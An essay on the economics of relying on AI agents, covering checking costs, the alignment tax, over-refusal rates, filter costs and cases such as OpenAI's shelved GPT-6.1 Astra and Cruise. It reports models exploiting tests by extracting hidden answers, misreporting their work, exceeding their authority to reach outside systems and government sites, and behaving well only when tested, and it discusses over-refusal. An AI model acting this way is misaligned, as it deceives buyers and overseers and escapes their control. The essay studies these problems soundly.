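The horizon figures are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest, and most human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling time, but that the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Where on the scale a model improves also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,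 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the testers counted attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Automatic tests appeal to buyers because they bring k close to zero, but d also falls if the agent learns to pass them without doing the work.

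### Why buyers still hold back

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs are messier. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If an uncaught error cost $5,000, the buyer in the example would lose $223 on each task it gave to an agent with a 46% success rate, even with checking. If the error cost $100, the buyer would gain about $42 per task. A failed experiment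 is often cheap to repeat, which may be why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily, with some running up bills of $23,000 a day.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work inside the two companies. Faisal reports that these came to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compared them with estimates that extend METR's chart to the same models using their scores on other tests. He found the chart-based estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which would put them at roughly nine hours and six hours.

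The comparison probably overstates the gap. Some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead. Naam discusses both objections. People also tend to give an agent harder work as it improves, which holds its success rate down. But the error would have to be very large to close a 30- or 40-fold gap.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried handing over its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. It gave six models 11 tasks and marked their work by the standards it applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real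 work?*, but still no model met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one organisation is a small sample.

Work that scores 65% can still be useful. The formula counts every result as right or wrong, but a person can often finish a half-good draft faster than write a new one. If repairing a faulty draft takes $80 of someone's time and writing a new one takes $200, the buyer saves $120 on each error the checker catches. Partly finished work is therefore worth much more to a buyer who already employs people able to finish it than to one who hoped to do without them.

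The models lag most in judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap may be closing, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But there is reason to expect the gap to last for a while, because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. AI therefore does best at work that is easy to check. Where checking needs an expert, p tends to be lower and k higher, and both count against handing the task over.

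Surveys provide further, though less direct, evidence that checking is an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking answers, was the most common concern about AI. The respondents were individuals, who may not decide what their employers buy. In the Bain survey of businesses, many companies reported only small savings from AI. Checking could have used up much of the saving, but companies could also have been slow to reorganise or have tried AI on unsuitable tasks. Both organisations have a commercial interest in AI, since Anthropic sells it and Bain advises companies on using it.

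Some buyers hold back simply because of the price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. If a person can do a task for $4, even a perfectly reliable model isn't worth $5 of inference. A cheaper model may be good enough, and may be no less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task. They also found that many models coped well when a tool failed but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. A buyer who tests an agent on carefully written requests may therefore get a lower p once the whole office is using it and wording requests differently.

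### Systems that advise and systems that act

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the market will not settle on AI that only gives advice and leaves people to act on it, even though buyers might prefer such AI when errors are so costly. Branwen called systems that only answer questions tool AIs, and systems that take actions themselves agent AIs. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, and a self-driving car is an agent.

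Branwen's economic argument is mostly about speed. When one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. The same limit applies in the $200 example. A person paid $50 an hour needs four hours to do the task and 48 minutes to check it, so one checker can get through at most five times as many tasks as one worker, even if the AI answers instantly.

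People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people teamed up with computers, strong players at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. In the formula, this would be a checker who catches few errors and spoils some correct results. Branwen adds that people who only supervise lose the skill they need to supervise well.

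Another argument for agents is that they will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiments to run should learn more than one that passively receives information. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act, which is what the buyer is least sure of when L is large.

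The strength of the economic argument depends on the size of L, the loss from an uncaught error. The table changes only L and keeps every other number from the example.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Checked use pays from | Checking stops being worth its cost at |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 26% | 56% |
| $5,000 | 78% | 99.1% |
| $500,000 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Branwen is clearly right when errors are cheap. A buyer who stands to lose $100 should let even a mediocre agent act alone. But when an error costs half a million dollars, the agent has to be nearly perfect to be worth using even with a checker.

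But a large L doesn't always keep people involved. A trading error can ruin a company, and Knight Capital nearly failed when its software ran up huge losses before anyone could stop it. Trading firms still let software act alone, because a trade that waits for a person's approval comes too late to make money. That lost profit counts toward k, and in high-frequency trading it makes k larger than the expected loss. A person stays involved only where checking costs less than the losses it prevents. When a competitor speeds up, delays can become too costly to justify checking, even if nobody's agents have become safer.

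Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. Ten years later, evidence from inside one developer fits both parts of that prediction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report from September, describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Mistakes in those decisions would do the most harm, and no automatic test could catch them.

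Buyers can also choose an option between an adviser and a fully independent agent by limiting what the agent can do, which reduces L without making the agent more accurate. Suppose a spending cap reduces the loss from an uncaught error from $5,000 to $500. Using the 95% agent unchecked then gains the buyer $160 a task instead of losing $65, which is better than the $120 gained by checking everything. The buyer gets the full benefit only if the agent respects the cap. If the agent would use a manager's login to get around it, the buyer could still lose $5,000 from an uncaught error. Controllability is therefore valuable even in a model that is no more accurate than its rivals, and developers that can show their agents stay within limits have a selling point.

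However, the buyer counts only its own losses. Suppose each uncaught error still does $5,000 of damage, but $4,000 of it falls on people outside the sale, such as a supplier's customers. The buyer then stops checking once the agent is about 95.6% reliable, instead of 99.1%. If the agent is 96% reliable, dropping the check saves the buyer about $4 per task but raises the expected loss to everyone else from $16 to $160 per task.

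## What restrictions and safety work cost the developer

An agent that respects a spending cap is worth money to a buyer, but the developer has to pay for the training and testing that make it do so. Some restrictions also make a model worse at tasks its customers want done. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, time or lost performance involved in getting an AI system to do what people intend, compared with building the same system without trying. The idea came from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised it.

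*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes of this tax. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system eliminates all of its performance. Real systems fall in between, though a few have performed better after being aligned.

### Three kinds of tax

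Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three burdens of aligning a model in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the finished model worse at something. A development tax is the money and effort spent aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay to its release.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for it. Suppose a safer model does slightly worse at a task, but catches up if it makes two attempts and keeps the better one. Its inference cost doubles, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra attempts add 30% to the average cost. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.)

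A buyer might hardly notice such a tax. In the hypothetical $200 task, where inference cost $5, a 100% tax would reduce the buyer's gain from $120 to $115. But the buyer would notice if another developer sold an equally good model without the tax. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch models. The leading models are now close enough in price for this to matter. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra that are identical to those of Claude Fable 5.2.

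Leike uses DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as an example of a tax that may have driven customers away. OpenAI launched it with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, but Leike warns that they differed in other ways too. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download.

The delay from alignment work can shrink with practice. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the delay to keep shrinking indefinitely, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need new methods and the old code will be of limited help.

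The performance tax matters less when a developer is not selling the work. Suppose a developer uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model, and the computing would cost 1% of the model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which is expensive but possibly affordable. Delay would still be a problem, because other AI development would continue in the meantime.

### From InstructGPT to agents

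The term became common after OpenAI used it in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*). The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text and often answered a request with more requests. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers from the model. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

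After this training, the model did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The new training used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Leike roughly guessed that the whole development cost, including researchers and contractors, was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's.

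OpenAI got a much better product for this money. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For most customers, the extra training improved performance overall, because a model that follows instructions is more useful than one that needs specially worded prompts to do the same task.

Later results were mixed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that similar training made Anthropic's small models worse on many tests but improved its larger ones on some. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave average exam scores of 73.7% before such training and 74.0% after it. However, the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether it was right. Exam scores don't measure that loss, but it would make the model less useful to a buyer who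 wants to check only the uncertain answers.

Those models mostly answered questions. Usefulness and control can conflict more directly in agents, because an agent that keeps trying when it hits an obstacle finishes more tasks but is also more likely to try something it shouldn't. A developer can train an agent to ask permission, but every question uses some of the time the buyer hoped to save.

### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

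Developers can usually choose from several safety measures, and some give much more safety for the money than others. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer is considering four measures.

| Measure | Profit lost per year | Expected harm avoided per year | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous requests | $20 million | $200 million | $10.00 |
| Human approval before irreversible actions | $60 million | $240 million | $4.00 |
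| Longer testing before each release | $100 million | $150 million | $1.50 |
| Refusing all questions about chemistry | $80 million | $40 million | $0.50 |

A choice is efficient if it avoids the most harm for a given loss of usefulness, measured here by lost profit. If the developer adds the measures in the order of the table, it avoids $200 million of harm for $20 million, then $440 million for $80 million, then $590 million for $180 million. On a graph, these points form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, because each measure avoids less harm per dollar than the one before.

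How far along the curve the developer goes depends on how much profit it is willing to give up. Suppose it bears 15% of any harm through lost customers and damages. If it cares only about profit, it will install the filter, which costs $20 million and saves it $30 million, but it won't add human approval, which costs $60 million and saves it $36 million. A developer willing to sacrifice some profit might do both. When everyone's losses are counted, longer testing is worthwhile too, but the chemistry ban is not, even ignoring the students and chemists who would lose a useful tool.

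Better techniques can provide the same safety at lower cost. If researchers halve the cost of human approval to $30 million, and it saves the developer $36 million, even a developer that cares only about profit will adopt it, more than doubling the harm it avoids. That is a good reason to work on cheaper safety measures. But a developer that already had both measures might just keep the savings.

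This reasoning assumes that developers choose measures for their efficiency. A company might do so if it takes the dangers seriously but hurries because it fears a less careful rival. Employees who could quit in protest might also push for efficient measures, because they know the systems and can see whether the company keeps its word. Pressure from politicians or the public is less predictable. A chemistry ban is easy to announce and for outsiders to check, so a company might adopt it to satisfy critics while neglecting a cheaper measure that prevents more harm.

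A useful model can also prevent harm. If a model helps hospitals find security flaws before criminals do, delaying it by a month leaves those flaws open a month longer. Someone who cared only about reducing total harm would sometimes want fewer restrictions.

### Refusals and filters

Researchers measure over-refusal by writing harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) used 250 of these requests, such as asking how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its default instructions, refused 38% outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used 80,000 requests and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. So developers in those years mostly had to accept more refusals of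 harmless requests in order to block more harmful ones.

Those rates are higher than a typical customer would see, because the researchers chose requests that models were likely to get wrong. Figures from real traffic are much lower. Anthropic has published some for its constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block those about, for example, chemical weapons. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference cost by 23.7%.

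Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% and about 1% extra computing. Most of the reduction in computing came from checking in two stages. The first test uses signals from inside the model as it works and needs very little computing. It screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. A buyer saves money in the same way by checking only the tasks an agent flags as uncertain.

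The example of the hypothetical developer with the $7.2 billion model shows how much the change is worth. To break even, the developer had to sell 750 million tasks a month, each costing 20 cents in inference.

| | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inference per task | 4.7 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Extra inference per month | $36 million | $1.5 million |
| Harmless tasks refused per month | 2.85 million | 375,000 |
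| Margin lost on refused tasks per month | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |

At 2025 costs, the extra computing alone would raise the break-even target by about 6%, enough to cause disagreement inside the company. At 2026 costs, it would raise the target by about 0.25%. These are Anthropic's own figures for one kind of filter, but protection against some severe misuse appears to have become cheap.

Restrictions also affect some users more than the average suggests. Most people never ask a question that resembles a request for a weapon, while a biologist or security tester may do so every day. OpenAI said the stricter cybersecurity safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra might constrain some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A security company that is repeatedly blocked may cancel its whole contract, which would cost OpenAI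 far more than the margin on the refused tasks.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The largest safety costs may come from delays. OpenAI began slowing some of its work in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules.

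OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. No customer pays directly for containing such models, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that it may now take substantial computing power and slow down training.

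OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

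Jain said OpenAI had to balance the model's increased persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A week earlier, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

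GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement and two and a half to seven weeks after any October date. By OpenAI's account, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but admitted that it had more to do. The complaints don't establish whether the early stopping resulted from training the agent not to push ahead.

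There seems to be no public figure for what the decision cost. In the break-even example, losing six weeks of a twelve-month selling period would raise the monthly sales target by 13%. OpenAI probably lost less than that suggests, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and released two cheaper models in the GPT-6.1 series that autumn. It gave up the extra revenue from a better model for a few weeks, plus whatever it had spent on a model it never sold.

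A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, because an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its authority would soon lose customers. The pauses in training are better evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety work its customers can't see, though it also had reason to fear the consequences if its agents broke into more government systems. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the new model's release, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

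In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The company that designs the tests and sets the standard also loses money if the model fails.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was over limits on how customers may use a model. Anthropic had supplied models to the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put them on the government's classified networks. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

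Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes a statement in which Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

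On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Department of War's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Hegseth had implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic.

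The department had made two parallel designations, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reported. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, and the third dissented.

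On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary nearly unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to rehear the case because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

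The dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic's sales. Its revenue grew by 144% in the quarter after the designation, though nobody knows how much it would have grown otherwise. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic expects to keep speaking out, although it told investors that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, or visa trouble for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

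In another federal action, the Commerce Department in June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider a government willing to shut off the company's main product overnight. The restriction has since ended, but Anthropic lists its possible return among the risks to its business.

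The two prohibitions protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, such as Americans whom the military might otherwise watch. The buyer wanted the restrictions gone and could punish the company for keeping them. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from its staff and other customers, but it could hardly have counted on that to make up for its losses. So the dispute is better evidence than the shelved Astra model that a developer will sometimes accept losses for safety the market doesn't reward.

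### Does safety work pay for itself?

Some people think the idea of an alignment tax is misleading, because restrictions often make a model more valuable. InstructGPT could produce a much narrower range of text than GPT-3, but far more of it was useful. Other restrictions remove abilities that nobody would buy. For example, no company needs an invoice agent to plan for the next billion years, so a developer could prevent such planning without losing a sale.

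They also doubt that a small tax would ruin a developer, because that would happen only in a very efficient market where customers leave over tiny differences. A few large companies dominate advanced AI, and such companies can often survive a delay. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for months before releasing it in 2023. In some industries, competition has eased once a few firms were established, but it has not eased in AI so far. OpenAI released several models between September and November 2026 and cut Astra's price, and some developers have weakened earlier safety commitments.

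A related proposal is to look for "alignment windfalls", meaning work that helps make much more powerful future AI safe and also improves a company's finances within a year. The usual example is training from human feedback. Another is Elicit, an AI research assistant that breaks a question into steps its users can inspect. Those users stake their reputations on the answers, so transparency makes the product easier to sell. A reputation for safety may also help a company hire good researchers.

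Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, summed up the commercial case for safety in the title "If your model is going to sell, it has to be safe". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, emphasized pressure from society more than from customers. He argued that governments and the public will not let companies deploy powerful systems that nobody can control, so developers must solve alignment before they can profit from them.

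The business case for control is stronger for agents than for chatbots. A consumer chatbot can make money by keeping people entertained, and users may reward it for flattering them. A company that buys an agent to process invoices gains nothing from a longer conversation. It wants an agent that follows instructions, protects private data and doesn't fake test results. Developers have already put enormous effort into capability, so the next improvement in control may cost them less than the next improvement in capability and sell just as well.

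Critics reply that commerce rewards systems that appear to do what users want, even when they don't. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks, but one reports its ten failures and the other reports that everything went well. After a short trial without careful checking, a buyer would prefer the second. GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault of this kind, and OpenAI caught it. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass both the developer's checks and the buyer's trial with its faults undetected.

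The methods that make today's products behave well may also fail on more capable ones. Training a model by rewarding answers that people like works only while people can tell good answers from bad. A developer that has fixed every fault its customers complain about may wrongly conclude that its systems are safe and spend too little on looking for hidden faults.

A different weakness of Aschenbrenner's argument is that it depends on officials who understand the danger, listen to the right experts and have the power to stop a release. Even with such officials, rules about deployment would not cover what happens inside the company before release. For example, the OpenAI model that accessed outside systems during a cyber test had not been released.

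Almost everyone agrees that developers will pay to make agents follow instructions, because customers notice when they don't. The two sides disagree about whether that work will also prevent rarer and better-hidden failures. Critics would rather direct extra money and attention to research with no immediate commercial use, such as finding out whether a model is concealing its aims, since companies will fund profitable research anyway. Within a company, though, research without immediate commercial use has to compete for chips and staff with projects that would bring in revenue next quarter.

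## What happens when customers cannot trust a system

Buyers can tolerate a fairly unreliable model if they check every result. Once they stop checking, they are relying on the developer, and a single bad failure, even one at another company, may make them reconsider whether to trust it.

A failure can cost a company money in four ways. Customers may leave, or they may stay but go back to checking the work. A regulator may suspend the service. The company may also have to hold a product back while it repairs the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies sometimes deny that anything went wrong. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied responses to AI failures in 9,705 entries from three public databases and found denial and avoidance common enough to need their own category, alongside restrictions on the system, legal enforcement and financial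 measures.

### How distrust reduces revenue

If an agent again does the $200 task, and gets it right 99.5% of the time, unchecked use is worth $169 to the buyer and checked use about $152, so the buyer doesn't check. Then the buyer reads about a similar agent's mistake and starts to believe the true rate is 98%. At that rate unchecked use would be worth $91 and checked use $141, so the buyer brings the checker back. The most the buyer would pay for the agent's help has fallen by $28 a task, although the agent is as accurate as before.

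A company loses revenue much more abruptly when a regulator suspends its service than when customers leave after a failure. Suppose the company has sales of $20 million a month. Losing 2% of its customers reduces sales by $400,000 a month, while a suspension immediately stops the full $20 million, and the company still has to pay for its staff and computers.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, faced such a suspension after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

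California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials complained that Cruise had not shown them footage of the dragging at their first meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than deliberate deceit. Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

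Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case. It also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

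One crash does not account for the whole $10 billion. Cruise was already losing large sums, and General Motors attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. General Motors might have given up on Cruise even without the crash. But by then Cruise had gone more than a year without paying passengers, while Waymo, its main rival, kept adding them.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has had a much better record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.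 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

Both facts can be true because a crash average is a poor measure of how the cars handle rare situations. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If, to invent some figures, one ride in a thousand met an unusual road closure and the car made a mistake in a tenth of those, there would be more than 50 mistakes a week. If hardly any of them caused a crash, the injury figures would still look excellent, even though the police would be furious about the mistakes.

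People also make mistakes at road closures, but they make different ones, while cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software. The cars can also all need help at once, so a remote team that is cheap to run and large enough for an ordinary day can be too small in an emergency. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and the backlog left some cars stuck in the road.

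California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where they had gone wrong, and let them keep operating elsewhere. A business would do much the same with the invoice agent that fails on foreign currency, keeping it for other invoices. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country too, for the second time in 2026. Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and that one still had no fix. The company has repairs to pay for and has lost its freeway fares, though no figure for those is public. It kept its city service, and there is no sign so far that passengers are leaving.

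Cruise's car seriously injured someone and Waymo's, in this episode, hurt nobody, so the comparison between the two companies is imperfect. But California could limit Waymo's suspension to freeways partly because it knew what had gone wrong. A regulator that doubts a company's account cannot safely decide which part of the service to leave running.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented or famous characters, and many used it for companionship. In 2023, it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after several families sued it over their teenage children's suicides and self-harm. Its chief executive attributed the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

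The accounts suggest that Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing had mostly to do with causes other than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration.

| | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
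| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

In 2026, Character.ai spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and salaries. Even in its best month for revenue, that would have left it more than $4 million short before legal bills. If revenue in August was no higher than that peak, all other costs, including legal bills, came to less than $5 million a month. The lawsuits therefore explain at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably much less. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

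The company had cut the cost of computing by almost half in two years by renting cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of training its own. This was a large saving, but not nearly enough. The company also added advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026.

The safety restrictions do not account for much of the gap either. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) linked the change to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* put under-18s at around 10% of roughly 20 million monthly users and gave a forecast annual revenue run rate of $50 million for the end of that year. If those users spent as much as everyone else and all of them left, the company would lose $5 million a year in revenue,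 while its total losses were running at around $100 million a year.

People who enjoyed AI companions also kept paying for them, regardless of what they had read about the deaths. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier.

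But lawsuits can do damage beyond legal costs, because a company that loses money every month depends on investors, and few will fund one that faces claims of unknown size. Bot Mutiny recounts Koebler's point that OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous costs but have repeatedly raised new cash, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising. Character.AI could do neither, and many of its employees quit because they doubted it would last. The lawsuits did not cause its losses, but they may well have deterred investors who could have covered them.

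Character.AI had also lost its founders and several researchers to Google in 2024. Google licensed the company's technology at the same time, in a deal that The Wall Street Journal reported was worth $2.7 billion. The Information reported that the deal bought out Character.AI's investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. If so, the investors who had financed the risky early product had mostly taken their profit two years before the bankruptcy, which must have made it less of a warning to later investors.

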